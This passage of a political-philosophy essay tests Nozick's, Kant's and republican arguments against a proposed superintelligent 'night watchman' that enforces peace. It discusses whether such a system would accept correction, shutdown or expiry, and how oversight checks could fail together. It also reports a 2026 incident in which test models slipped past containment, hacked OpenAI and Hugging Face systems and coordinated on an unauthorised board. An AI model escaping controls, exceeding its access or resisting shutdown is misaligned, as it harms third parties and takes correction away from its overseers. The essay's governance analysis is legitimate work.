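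Kant's remedy is a public authority whose laws come from the united will of the people. He argued that anyone who makes a rule for somebody else may wrong him, but that nobody has a complaint if all decide the same thing for all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he gave every rational being a duty to enter such an order as well as an innate right to freedom. He allowed people to force others into it if they could not avoid dealing with one another. So the independent has no right to stay outside, and nobody owes him compensation for bringing him in. The guards can't use this argument to sign him up as a customer, though, because their firm would also have to join and submit to the same courts.

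Anarchists will ask where this united will is. No legislature has had the consent of everyone under it, and Kant's own fell far short. He denied the vote to women, apprentices and most servants, but thought a state could still give them law as long as it respected their natural freedom and equality and let people rise to full citizenship. If a state that left out most adults could act for everyone, it is not obvious why a careful dominant agency couldn't. Probably the best answer is that a state at least claims to act for everyone, so the women Kant left out could demand the vote from it, while an independent who never hired the agency can demand very little from it.

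A public authority could still employ a superintelligent watchman, as a court employs bailiffs, provided that the watchman did not also make the law and have the last word on what it meant.

### The kind master

Republicans begin with the example of a slave whose kind master never gives him an order and lets him live as he likes. Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican, defines freedom as the absence of domination and says this slave is unfree, because he keeps his pleasant life only as long as the master wishes. Anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference has to call him free. Ripstein finds Pettit's idea in Kant too. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant rejected paternal government for people capable of having rights, even under a benevolent ruler.

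Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's definition of domination to a superintelligence with a limited mandate. Even if it were benevolent, it would dominate people who had no effective way to contest what it did. Republicans usually want to reform a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost doubts that this would help when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the institution and everyone else.

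A slave owner can change his mind, but the designers of a night watchman hope to build a system that cannot. If they succeed, the watchman is certain to enforce its short list of prohibitions and do nothing more. The designers could then reply that it has no power to interfere at will, just as a bank vault with a time lock does not dominate the manager who can't open it until morning.

But the bank chose the lock, knows what it does and can replace it. A slave whose owner is by temperament incapable of cruelty, and as dependable as any lock, is very safe. He still has no say in what the owner permits and cannot correct the owner's sincere misunderstandings. A fixed disposition protects people against a change in the protector's motives, but not against a bad rule or a misreading of a good one, and it may make those mistakes harder to repair.

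Pettit gives an example of interference without domination. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. That evening he begs for it and the friend refuses. The friend has interfered, but he is following the man's own instruction, which the man can cancel by tomorrow. By this standard, a watchman's built-in restraint is a real check if the people under the watchman chose the restraint and can change it. If a laboratory chose it, they are at the laboratory's mercy. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that the programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". Other people would have to live under the laws made by a night watchman's programmer.

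Christian List and Laura Valentini object to the way republicans measure freedom. On that measure, legitimate force takes no freedom away, so a justly convicted prisoner is as free in his cell as he was outside. They would rather say that he has lost his freedom, and then ask whether taking it was justified. Pettit can reply that the cell limits the prisoner's choices, as an illness might, without putting him at anybody's mercy. The same objection applies to Kant's robber. Perhaps the guard does reduce the robber's freedom, and Kant has shown only that the guard was right to do it, but a protector needs only that justification.

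The power to change the watchman also has to work in practice. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown, and Rost considers why a system able to resist would accept them. It might value accepting them, or it might conclude that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. Either way, people would depend on its character, as the slave depends on the master's. It might instead be built so that it could not resist, however capable it became. That would be a real check, but nobody has shown how to build it. Or the system might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the protector its designers wanted.

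### Who checks the checkers?

Suppose engineers solve this problem and a council can switch the watchman off. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has argued that any body able to check the powerful is itself powerful, and that freedom as republicans define it is therefore impossible. The council could threaten to switch the watchman off, which would give it power over every country that fears invasion. If voters can dismiss the council, a majority of them has power over the rest. Adding a higher body would only transfer the unchecked power to that body.

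Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, whether it is a single person or an organised group. Millions of voters who might in theory combine against someone are not yet an agent. That seems right, but it does not rule out domination by a council of governments, which is already organised.

Republicans have an older answer in the mixed constitution, where several bodies check one another in a circle. Judges can strike down what a parliament does, the parliament can remove ministers, the ministers control the police, and the judges need the police to carry out their rulings. Simpson can say that all of them might collude, but they have different interests and would find it hard to collude in secret. If domination comes in degrees, his regress shows that nobody can be entirely free of it, but some governments still dominate people far less than others.

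Nozick's minimal state has no such circle. Mack points out that it is a business, with customers, a chief executive, a board and shareholders where other states have citizens, a president, a legislature and voters. It has internal rules but no constitution. Mack asks what would restrain it, whether any independent law would set out people's rights in detail, and how well such a law would stand up to the state's own demands.

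Customers' freedom to leave is a weak check on the firm that acts as Nozick's state. Competition restrains an ordinary business because the business cannot close its rivals by force. That firm, however, decides whether a rival's procedures are reliable enough, and it may insist on inspecting them. A customer who cancels his policy becomes an independent, so the firm he left will judge whether he may enforce his own rights. Locke thought that people would do better to remain in the state of nature than to submit to a monarch who judges his own case, and his objection seems to apply equally to a firm that does so.

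Nozick could answer that customers would refuse to join a firm that did not accept outside arbitration. Their contracts might then serve as something like a constitution. But this would do little for the independents, who have no contract and need the protection most.

### Courts, treaties and rival watchmen

Neyman at least sketches some institutions. For cases where the watchman's rules are unclear, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that a group of people, of AI systems, or of people with AI assistance could decide what the rules mean, as courts do with statutes. This meets Kant's demand that somebody other than the parties should settle a dispute, and it could give people a place to argue with the watchman, which republicans want. Neyman does not say who would appoint the panel. The panel would also have no force of its own, so a ruling against the watchman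 would take effect only if the watchman obeyed it.

One commenter doubted that a shortage of impartial judges was ever the problem, because people with little stake in a dispute are easy enough to find, but powerful governments have rarely deferred to them. Putting AI systems on the panel would also raise a problem of legitimacy. Kolt expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce law, and argues that this will call into question theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

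A panel is also slow, and an invasion might be over before the panel met. Neyman proposes instead that the watchman simulate a particular panel and follow the agreement its members would reach. That solves the speed problem, and a good enough simulation might be as accurate as the panel. But even a perfect forecast of a jury's verdict does not convict anyone. A defendant can address a jury, object to a juror and appeal, and he can do none of this when the watchman predicts the verdict in private. In Kant's terms, the watchman would still be acting on its own judgement about what other people would think.

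A sensible compromise would be to treat the simulated ruling as provisional until the real panel confirms or reverses it. Kant thought of property similarly, as provisional until a public law confirms it. The compromise would work well enough for weapons the watchman had confiscated, but badly for weapons it had destroyed.

Neyman also suggests that the watchman could work out what deal the world powers would reach if they bargained fairly, with stronger powers counting for more, and then follow that deal. Governments might accept this, since it promises them roughly what they could get anyway. Kant and Pettit could not accept it, because the weakest countries, which need a protector most, would have the least influence over what counts as protecting them.

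Under Neyman's proposal, changing the watchman's duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers. This would stop any one government from turning the watchman against the others. It would also give the major powers some of the control that Pettit's drinker has over his key, although none of them could use it alone. Everyone else would be like the people in Kant's state who live under the laws but cannot vote. Neyman does not want the procedure to name the United States and China, because they may no longer matter much in a hundred years, and he compares such a clause to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power. But then someone has to decide which countries count as major powers, and if the watchman decides, it chooses who may correct it.

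Including more countries would make the arrangement fairer but harder to repair. Suppose the watchman has a serious fault, every country must agree to fix it, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. Two countries would both agree 64% of the time, five would all agree 33% of the time, and ten only 11%. Majority voting would avoid this problem, but a majority could then use the watchman against the minority, as Simpson would expect, and a country that feared being outvoted would be unlikely to sign.

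Neyman's fallback has two watchmen. China's oversees the American side, and America's oversees everybody else. Because they are equals that check each other, there is no body at the top for Simpson's regress to reach. The scheme also has a merit Neyman does not mention. Neither government could easily use its watchman on its own citizens, because the rival's watchman oversees them. But people everywhere would live under a power they could not control. Danes, for example, would answer to a system built in China, and Brazilians to one built in the United States.

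If the two watchmen disagreed, as they might over Taiwan, no judge would have authority over them. Kant would see this as a state of nature between two heavily armed parties. He wrote that nations, like individuals, need a constitution uniting them under one will, although he settled for a looser league for actual states. Followed strictly, his argument supports a single watchman under a public authority. The republican argument opposes a single watchman, so a designer cannot fully satisfy both.

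Neyman also considers dividing the work within one watchman. One system would decide what to do to keep the peace, another would check that this fell within the watchman's duties, and another would carry it out. He compares this to the branches of the American government. It roughly matches Kant's separation of powers, with the treaty in place of the legislature. The division would catch a mistake that only one system made but miss one that they all made, and systems with similar training would probably make many of the same mistakes.

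Rost sees a similar danger in human oversight. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to testify to a legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders if its answers are poor. Each check makes up for weakness in the others. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance, so the checks all fail together. Rost infers that any workable proposal would need several AI systems to check one another. But the overseers would then have to judge whether the systems were doing so, which takes the ability they lack.

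To the charge that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to give a negative result, Rost replies that existing institutions do not uniformly fail them. A night watchman might also do better than the broader authority he has in mind. He discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do. People need only judge its record, not follow its reasoning. Rost thinks a superintelligence would make this hard by changing the conditions under which people judge it, but "there have been no invasions" is easier to check than "the economy is as good as it could be". People would have more trouble checking the watchman's claim that it had prevented an invasion.

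Rost's model of a limited authority also requires people to renew the authority at intervals, which Neyman's plan does not. Neyman's watchman continues unless every major power agrees to change it, but under a renewal rule it would stop unless they agreed to keep it. Rome's dictators held their emergency powers for at most six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned.

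Renewal would give governments regular control over the watchman, but it would also let any one of them threaten to refuse unless the others made concessions. If one did refuse, the arms race that the watchman had ended might start again. If renewal required all ten powers to agree, and each independently had an 80% chance of voting for it, the watchman would lapse about nine times in ten. An expiry date also works only if the watchman stands down when it arrives. Cincinnatus cared what other Romans thought of him, and they could have made him regret staying on, but a superintelligent watchman might have neither reason to give up power.

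## Does the argument hold when the protector is far stronger than everyone else?

Nozick's dominant agency is stronger than its neighbours because it has more customers and more guards, but like them it sometimes gets robbery investigations wrong and often arrives late. A superintelligent protector might solve nearly every crime and arrive before most of them happen. Nozick's argument relies on the agency's ignorance as well as its strength, so a protector that was far stronger and far less ignorant could have quite different permissions.

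### When every human court looks unreliable

Nozick let the agency forbid procedures that are much more likely than its own to punish innocent people. But he thought people must tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own, meaning those that are only slightly riskier, since their own will look slightly riskier than somebody else's.

Part of the reason is that people disagree about what a court should aim at. A strict court deters more crime but also punishes more innocent people. Suppose these are the yearly figures per 100,000 people, and that each person decides how much worse it is to suffer a wrongful punishment than a crime, then adds up the harms.

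| Procedure | Innocent people punished | Victims of crime | Total if wrongful punishment is 5 times as bad | Total if it is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient court | 10 | 2,200 | 2,250 | 2,400 |
| Strict court | 30 | 2,000 | 2,150 | 2,600 |
| Watchman | 1 | 100 | 105 | 120 |

Someone who uses a weight of 5 prefers the strict court, and someone who uses 20 prefers the lenient one. Nozick doubted that the moral law settles which weight is right, so the supporters of each court must tolerate the other. But anyone who cares only about these two harms will prefer the watchman, whatever the weight. Nozick's reasons for tolerance apply between courts of similar quality, but they don't obviously require the watchman to tolerate a court that does worse on both harms.

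Nozick also held that nobody may punish a suspect without first establishing guilt from the best feasible position for finding out. In the world he described, a careful trial might meet that standard. But if a watchman will tell anyone who asks whether a suspect is guilty, no human court does. The watchman could then forbid every court on Earth to punish anybody, without claiming any right that Nozick denied to other people.

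Whether the neighbourhood limit prevents this depends on how far the neighbourhood extends, which Nozick did not say. Perhaps a court is too dangerous only if its risk to people exceeds some fixed level. A court that wrongly convicts one innocent defendant in a hundred is no more dangerous after the watchman arrives than before. But people often judge a risk by comparing it with the alternatives. Operating with unwashed hands was normal practice for a surgeon in 1800 and would be grossly negligent today, although the danger to the patient is the same.

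The watchman would also have to prove itself, because Nozick gave everyone the right to see evidence that a procedure is reliable before submitting to it. If a human court wrongly convicts one innocent defendant in a hundred, the watchman could show with 95% confidence that it does better by trying about 300 innocent people without convicting any. To show that its error rate is a hundred times lower, it would need to try about 30,000. People would have to know by some other means that all of them were innocent, and the result would mean little if the watchman behaved differently once the tests were over. So people might have good evidence that the watchman was better than their courts long before they had good evidence that it was better by enough to justify closing them.

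A near-perfect judge also has much less reason to forbid anything. Nozick's case for restraining independents depends on people not knowing who is guilty, and he wondered whether anyone could claim the right to stop a guilty person's punishment if all the facts were known. The watchman would come close to knowing them all, including whether the neighbour had robbed the man at the gate. It would not have to ban private punishment, because it would have no ground for holding the man back if the neighbour was guilty, and could step in as the man raised his fist if the neighbour was innocent.

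Nozick's other reason for banning risky acts was fear. Paying people after a wrongful punishment does not help those who live in fear of one. But people who knew that the watchman would always stop a wrongful punishment in time would have little to fear. Nozick also said that an agency must compensate people for making them wait while it investigates, and a watchman that could settle the matter in a minute would owe very little. Joe Bock could go on reading tea leaves to decide who took his rocking chair, because the watchman would stop him from punishing the wrong person.

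The permissive inference is the stronger of the two wherever the watchman can act at the last moment, because the risk that justified the ban is then gone. But the watchman must observe people closely enough to know when that moment has come. The inference also does not settle some disputes. Nozick pointed out that libertarians disagree about copyright, so two libertarian agencies might fight over whether a printer may publish a book. The watchman would have to choose a side even if it knew every fact about the printer and the author.

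### May the watchman stop a rival from arming?

A watchman could not wait until the last moment to deal with a rival as powerful as itself. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman would have the watchman either block the training of such systems or audit them closely enough to be sure that they won't do anything it would want to prevent.

Nozick addressed this problem when he asked why an agency may forbid unreliable procedures but may not forbid people to join its competitors. He drew on the ordinary doctrine of pre-emptive war. Under that doctrine, a country may strike first if a neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once it is ready, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger, even if countries that grow stronger often attack.

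Nozick's distinction between attacking and arming does not depend on how likely the harm is. He imagined a country that has started the countdown on a new device, which will conquer its neighbour with a certain probability and otherwise do nothing. The neighbour may act in self-defence even if the probability is low, and Nozick gave the example of a roulette wheel with a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of a war. But the neighbour may not attack a country that is only arming, even if its chance of eventually attacking is the same.

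Nozick thought the difference was whether the harm still depends on someone's decision. Once the countdown starts, it no longer does, but a country that is arming would still have to decide to attack. He suggested that nobody may forbid an act that would cause harm only if the agent later made another major decision to do wrong. One test is whether the act would still be wrong if the agent were unalterably set against that later decision. The rule does not cover an act that is part of a plan to do wrong.

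Suppose a state is training an AI system comparable to the watchman for defence and medical research. Its leaders could use the system to attack someone, but they have not decided to. Under Nozick's rule, the watchman has to leave them alone unless they are already planning an attack, so it would have to let its monopoly end.

Nozick recognised that if the agency must wait until its rival does something wrong, it may by then be too weak to respond. He replied that it is "not absurd" to hold that others may not interfere with the harmless early stages, even though they will be weaker later. That is a modest defence, but the alternative would give the protector very broad powers. Almost anything that makes a country richer or more inventive also makes it more dangerous, so a watchman that could suppress whatever might one day weaken its position could stop a country from building power stations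 or training engineers.

Those who would let the watchman suppress rivals can argue that the stakes differ from those in Nozick's world, where others can still respond if one agency does wrong. A superintelligence that wins once may never face another opponent. They can also criticize how Nozick counts risks. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, objected that Nozick looks at each risky act separately, as something one person does to another, although in ordinary life everyone creates risks and bears the risks of many other people. If forty developers each ran a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. People might reasonably tolerate any one of these developers but not all forty.

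Rabinowitz wanted public rules that limit the total risk anyone has to bear, and a fair, perhaps democratic, procedure for choosing who makes and enforces them. This deals with the forty developers better than Nozick's rule does. But it means abandoning the idea that a protector needs only the rights that any individual has, because no individual has the right to allocate risk among forty countries.

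### Systems that need no further decision

Nozick's rule protects a state that is training an AI system only if harm would require a further decision by the state's leaders, and a capable AI system might cause harm without one.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI said the models' actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. METR, an AI research institute, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*,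 2026).

People at OpenAI did make decisions that contributed to this, such as running the models under reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not have to stop. But these were errors of judgement about safety, and nobody seems to have decided to attack Hugging Face. Nozick's test asks what would have happened if OpenAI's staff had been unalterably opposed to such an attack. The attack would probably have happened anyway, so the rule does not protect tests of that kind.

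It seems a weak defense of the people who train AI agents to say that the agents made the decision themselves. Nozick's rule, as he first states it, protects acts that merely make it easier for other people to do wrong, such as publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system. If an AI system is another agent, perhaps its trainers are like the publisher. But people who read the plans can refuse to rob the bank, and they are answerable if they rob it.

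The robbers existed before anyone published the plans, whereas developers create the system that does the harm and shape how it behaves. Training an AI system that might act on its own is closer to starting the countdown on Nozick's device than to publishing the plans.

Nozick's remarks on "preventive restraint", which means restricting people because they might do wrong later, support this. He thought such restraint might be legitimate if those people were only mechanisms already in motion, with no decision left to make. He doubted that this describes many human beings, but it describes a running AI system much better.

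The July incident is still limited evidence. The models were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, and they broke into computers, which is much easier than overpowering a watchman. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a system unintentionally, so it supports forbidding states to train or run very capable systems without secure isolation, but not forbidding them to build such systems at all. Of Neyman's two options, then, Nozick's principles fit auditing better than blocking. A state that could show its system was secure would have a claim to go ahead.

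The same argument applies to whoever builds the watchman, because they could lose control of it too, with worse consequences. Other states could therefore argue that training the watchman is itself an act that may cause disaster without any further decision, and that they may stop it in self-defence. Nozick held that nobody may forbid others to join a protection agency just because it will become dominant. He based this on the rule about further decisions, and the watchman's builders cannot rely on that rule while denying it to their rivals.

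### What does the watchman owe an excluded state?

Even if the ban is justified, Nozick's principle of compensation still applies. He considered what a country would owe people it locked up because they were dangerous, though they had done nothing wrong. It might have to build them a guarded resort, with hotels and recreation, pleasant enough that other people would try to get in.

Suppose a state called Norland could build a system comparable to the watchman. The system would cost $30 billion a year and provide $50 billion in security and $40 billion in civil benefits such as new medicines, a net gain of $60 billion. If the watchman forbids this, Norland can use weaker systems that cost $10 billion and provide $25 billion in civil benefits, a net gain of $15 billion. Suppose the rest of the world would pay up to $200 billion a year to remove the danger posed by Norland's stronger system.

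| Standard | Norland's yearly claim |
|---|---|
| A free bargain | Between $45 billion and $200 billion |
| Full compensation | $45 billion, in money or protection |
| Nozick's principle | Enough to remove its disadvantage compared with other states |

Nozick rejected the free bargain as an unproductive exchange. He also rejected full compensation in most cases. A manufacturer who may not use his most profitable process because it is dangerous has no claim to compensation if he can still make a good living in other ways. Similarly, Norland has no claim for its lost medicines if no other state has a system like the one it wants. It does have a claim for its lost security, but the watchman can compensate for that by protecting Norland.

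Nozick also allowed a deduction from compensation. People who forbid an epileptic to drive need not pay the full cost of his taxis, because he saves the cost of running a car. If Norland would have spent $15 billion of its budget on security, the watchman could perhaps charge it that much for protection, even though Norland would also lose its AI system.

This seems too little, mainly because protection by a machine that someone else controls is worth less to Norland than protection it controls itself. If Norland values the watchman's protection at $30 billion instead of $50 billion, its net gain is $45 billion, which still leaves it $15 billion worse off than with its own system. Nozick conceded that a restriction as severe as detention would probably require full compensation. His resort example suggests checking the amount by asking whether any of the powers that control the watchman would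 trade places with Norland. They probably wouldn't, since they can vote on changes to the watchman and Norland can't, so the fairest compensation may be a vote.

Neyman instead proposes a ceiling on other systems that rises as the watchman improves itself. Suppose the rising ceiling lifts Norland's civil benefits from $25 billion this year to $30 billion next year, then $35 billion, then $40 billion. The annual shortfall from $40 billion would be $15 billion, then $10 billion, then $5 billion, then zero, for a total of $30 billion. The real loss would be larger, because Norland's own system would also have improved over those years. A rising ceiling is a good offer for a country that wants better medicine, but it gives nothing to one that wants independence, because the ceiling always stays below the watchman's own capability.

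Dalrymple's 2022 proposal guarantees every citizen a baseline of natural resources, whether or not the watchman has forbidden their country anything. Norlanders gain nothing from it if they are rich, while people in a poor country that could never have built a superintelligence might gain a great deal.

There is a serious problem with using Nozick's principle of compensation to justify a superintelligent watchman that protects everybody. In his story, nearly anyone can try to punish a thief, so a ban on private punishment restricts everyone who hasn't joined the protection agency, and the agency owes each of them protection. But only a few countries could build a rival to the watchman. The rest lose nothing when it forbids them to build one, so it owes them no compensation, and they would need some other ground for claiming its protection.

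Compensation was also supposed to discourage unnecessary bans. In Nozick's account, the people who benefit from a ban have to pay for it, so they won't impose one that costs more than it is worth to them. Neyman suggests that the watchman could earn the money by trading. That would spare taxpayers, but people who wanted a ban would no longer have to consider whether it was worth the cost.

Nozick noticed that keeping the total danger below some level does not always require a ban on everyone. It may be enough to pay some people to hold back, and they will compete to offer the lowest price. With forty developers who each run a 0.5% risk, allowing ten to continue would keep the total just under 5%, and the other thirty could accept payment to stop. This is cheaper and more respectful than forbidding all forty, but the ten that continued would be the ones that could afford to refuse the money,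 and they might be the most dangerous.

### One treaty instead of many contracts

Nozick did not think that a dominant agency has any special right to be dominant, just as a restaurant may serve the customers who choose it but has no right to be chosen. Each contract allows the agency to act for one more person. Because nearly everyone has asked a dominant agency to act for them, it overrides the wishes of very few people when it punishes someone.

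A superintelligent protector built by treaty between the United States and China would lack most of the individual consent behind Nozick's minimal state. Even if both governments spoke for every one of their citizens, they would represent a little over a fifth of the world's population, and nobody else would have agreed to the arrangement. Those citizens also could not cancel their protection, as customers of a private protection agency can.

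The treaty has one advantage over the market. In Nozick's story, nobody who buys a protection policy intends to found a state, so nobody debates what powers it should have. Governments signing a treaty would know what they were creating, and their citizens could object before it existed. The signatories would gain most, since they could inspect the protector and refuse changes to it.

A treaty might also prevent a race that separate decisions would produce. Nozick analysed a choice between two people in a state of nature, each of whom can either join a protection agency and try to stop the other from joining one, or do neither. His payoffs, with the first person's given first, were these:

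| | Second joins and obstructs | Second stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First joins and obstructs** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| **First stays out** | 0, 10 | x, x |

If x is 7, both would be better off staying out than both joining. But each does better by joining whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 0 and 10 is more than 7, so they end up with 5 each. Nozick remarked that the state, which some present as the solution to such dilemmas, would here be the unfortunate result of one.

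Two countries racing to build a superintelligence could be in the same position. A promise not to build one would not help much, because each country would gain by breaking it, and enforcing it would take the kind of power it forbids. If they build a watchman together and can both inspect it, neither can get 10 while leaving the other with 0. One commenter on Neyman's post doubted that they would need a superintelligence for this. He argued that countries can already make strong commitments by threatening nuclear retaliation, and that the difficulty is that they don't know what they want to commit to.

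Rabinowitz gives a reason to doubt how much such an agreement would justify. He considers people in a state of nature who disagree about when force is permissible and compromise because they would rather agree than fight. Each thinks the other extracted the compromise by threatening to impose a mistaken view. They may keep to it while neither is strong enough to get better terms, but neither will feel morally bound by it. If China accepted the watchman only because it feared losing the race, Chinese leaders might see the treaty this way, and so might Americans if theirs were the weaker position. The watchman would make the agreement impossible to break, but that would not make it any fairer.

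Consent also weakens as a protector becomes established. Rabinowitz imagined an old and sophisticated agency that tells its customers to give up Catholicism or lose their policies. On Nozick's view this wrongs nobody, because anyone who refuses can leave and enforce his own rights by approved methods, or accept the basic protection that the agency provides to independents. Rabinowitz asked whether that protection would include a lawyer, an appeal or a proper investigation, and found no answer in Nozick. He thought a competitor was unlikely to appear, because matching the agency's system would be very expensive and the agency might then forbid the new system. A watchman that suppresses rivals would rule out competitors entirely, so a treaty has to settle in advance what Nozick hoped customers could bargain for later.

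Neyman also allows for a single leading developer or country to build the watchman alone. This has less consent behind it than a treaty, since people who pay for a chatbot have not asked its maker to police the world. But Nozick thought anyone may help an unwilling victim whose rights are under threat, so a lone builder would need no special authority to stop an invasion or a massacre. It would need more authority to forbid other countries from building AI systems or to resist every attempt to shut the watchman down.

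### Would one developer get far enough ahead?

Nozick expected one protection firm to win nearly all the customers because protection is worth little to people whose opponents have a stronger protector.

Unlike with protection, customers lose little by using the second-best AI model for most tasks, such as writing a program or summarising a contract, so the market has not settled on one company. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another on public tests, often within months. This is some evidence against a single protector emerging from ordinary competition, and Dalrymple no longer expects one for similar reasons.

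Public tests don't cover every model, though. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model it used only internally, so a company could have a much larger lead than its customers know.

A short lead could also matter more if progress speeds up. If one developer is always three months ahead and capability doubles every year, its system is about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Neyman thinks his proposal makes the most sense if the last step to superintelligence takes only a year or two, and in that case a lead that hardly matters today might become decisive.

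If that happened, the dominant system would belong to whoever happened to be ahead when progress accelerated, and most people might learn about it only afterwards. Nozick's agency, by contrast, grows out of many small choices by people looking for protection. If several developers stayed close together instead, no watchman could stop all the others by force. Neyman's suggestions for that case include a watchman that relies on diplomacy and an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect one another's training. These arrangements would leave each country able to defend itself, so they would take much less from the countries outside them. They would also protect people less reliably, because a government that had decided to go to war could ignore them.

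## What counts as interference when one agent affects everything?

A watchman strong enough to stop any war would change what every government does, including governments it never contacts. Generals would give up planning invasions, small countries would spend less on their armies, and negotiators could no longer use threats that their predecessors had relied on. Whether the watchman interferes with any of these people depends on how interference is defined, and the proposals mostly don't define it.

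### Crossing a right or preventing an act

On one definition, one person interferes with another only by infringing the other's rights. Nozick used a similar idea to judge whether people with few options act voluntarily. He wrote that other people's actions always limit what someone can do, but make that person's choice involuntary only if the others had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and agree about which partners are most desirable. The most popular man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought they still choose voluntarily, because the other fifty were entitled to marry as they did.

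By the same reasoning, a raider has no complaint when a guard turns him back, since he had no right to raid. This removes the protector's paradox, but what counts as interference now depends on which rights are on the list. If the list gave rulers a right not to hear criticism, a watchman could jail every critic and it would not count as interference.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this definition made a common defence of private property circular. Suppose someone pitches a tent in a stranger's large garden and the police carry him out. In the ordinary sense, they have stopped him from doing something he wanted to do. A libertarian who says they have not reduced his freedom, because the garden belongs to someone else, has already assumed that the owner's title is good, so the libertarian cannot then defend such titles by saying that they protect freedom.

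A night watchman that enforces non-interference would be enforcing a particular list of rights. This does little damage to Nozick, who started from rights and did not try to derive them from freedom. It is a bigger problem for anyone who presents the night watchman as a neutral machine that only enforces non-interference.

Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, defines unfreedom without reference to rights. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he holds that a person is unfree to do something if someone else makes it impossible, or would make it impossible if the person tried. A guard who holds back a murderer therefore interferes just as much as a murderer who ties up his victim. A threat to punish someone afterwards does not make him unfree, because he can still do the thing and take the punishment. So a weak watchman that only fined invaders would leave them free to invade, but one that would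 disable their tanks would not.

Every act requires particular things and places, such as a path, a tool or the use of one's own limbs. If a guard blocks a raider from a path, the raider loses the use of it, and the guard, or anyone he lets through, has it instead. Steiner concluded that interference moves liberty from one person to another without changing the total, and he called this the law of conservation of liberty. If he is right, a protector can promise only to distribute liberty better, not to increase it.

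That accounting is hard to accept in full. If raiders burn the only bridge between two villages and go home, nobody can cross, and it seems perverse to say that the liberty to cross has passed to someone else. But Steiner also gives a useful test for a list of rights. He thinks they must be "compossible", meaning that everyone can respect all of them at once. Rights over separate things pass the test, because a farmer's duty to stay off one field never clashes with his duty to stay off another. A right to rescue fails it if a guard can rescue someone only by taking another person's boat. A watchman with a compossible list could always respect everyone's rights, though it might be unable to protect them all.

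### Compared with what?

Whichever definition the designers choose, they need a baseline situation to compare with what the watchman does. Nozick needed one too. He wrote that something fully compensates a person for an act if it leaves him no worse off than he would have been without the act, then added, "Shamelessly, I ignore general problems about the counterfactual". He also set aside the case of someone whose position was already getting worse, for whom the baseline could be either where he was or where he was heading.

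A watchman that bans war runs into both problems because the ban changes each side's fallback, meaning what it gets if negotiations fail, as a commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* observed. Suppose two countries share a river, where Upland controls the source and Lowland has the stronger army. A jointly run dam would be worth $100 billion a year if they could agree on how to divide it. Suppose also that they always split equally whatever the agreement adds to their combined fallbacks, and that the fallbacks are as follows.

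| Situation | Lowland's fallback | Upland's fallback | Lowland's share of the deal | Upland's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the watchman | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Now, if there were no watchman | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Now, with the watchman | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

In each row the agreement adds 40, and each country gets 20. Lowland's fallback is worse in the second row because Upland has been rearming. In the third row neither side can attack, so Upland keeps the water if the talks fail.

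Lowland has lost 30 compared with the world before the watchman, and 15 compared with a world that never had one. A designer might prefer to compare the watchman's conduct with a world in which it exists and does nothing, but the value of that baseline depends on what the two countries expect. If both know that it will stay out, Lowland gets 45 and the loss is again 15. If they wrongly expect it to step in, Lowland gets 30 and the watchman seems to have had no effect. The countries' beliefs about the watchman can therefore shift billions of dollars between them even when it does nothing.

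Someone who defines interference by rights will answer that Lowland has lost only the power to threaten an invasion it had no right to carry out. That may be correct, but if Lowland has a good claim to half the river and no court has ever enforced it, the army was its only way to do so, and Lowland is in the position of the man at the gate. By Nozick's principle of compensation, the watchman would then have to uphold the claim itself. The watchman can't tell whether it owes Lowland anything until somebody decides who owns the water.

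The commenter assumed the second baseline because he expected major powers to object to any version that left them worse off than the default course of events. He also thought a compromise was possible if the gains were large enough. Suppose that without the watchman there is a 20% chance that the talks fail and each side gets only its fallback. On average, Lowland would get 41 and Upland 51. The watchman removes this risk and gives them 30 and 70. If Upland pays Lowland 11, Lowland is no worse off and Upland is still 8 better off. The countries would have to agree on the payment before switching the watchman on, because afterwards Upland would have no reason to offer it.

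The starting date also matters if the watchman makes existing borders the fallback. If governments knew it would protect whatever land they held on a certain day, they would have a strong reason to seize disputed land shortly before then.

### Baselines in a toy world

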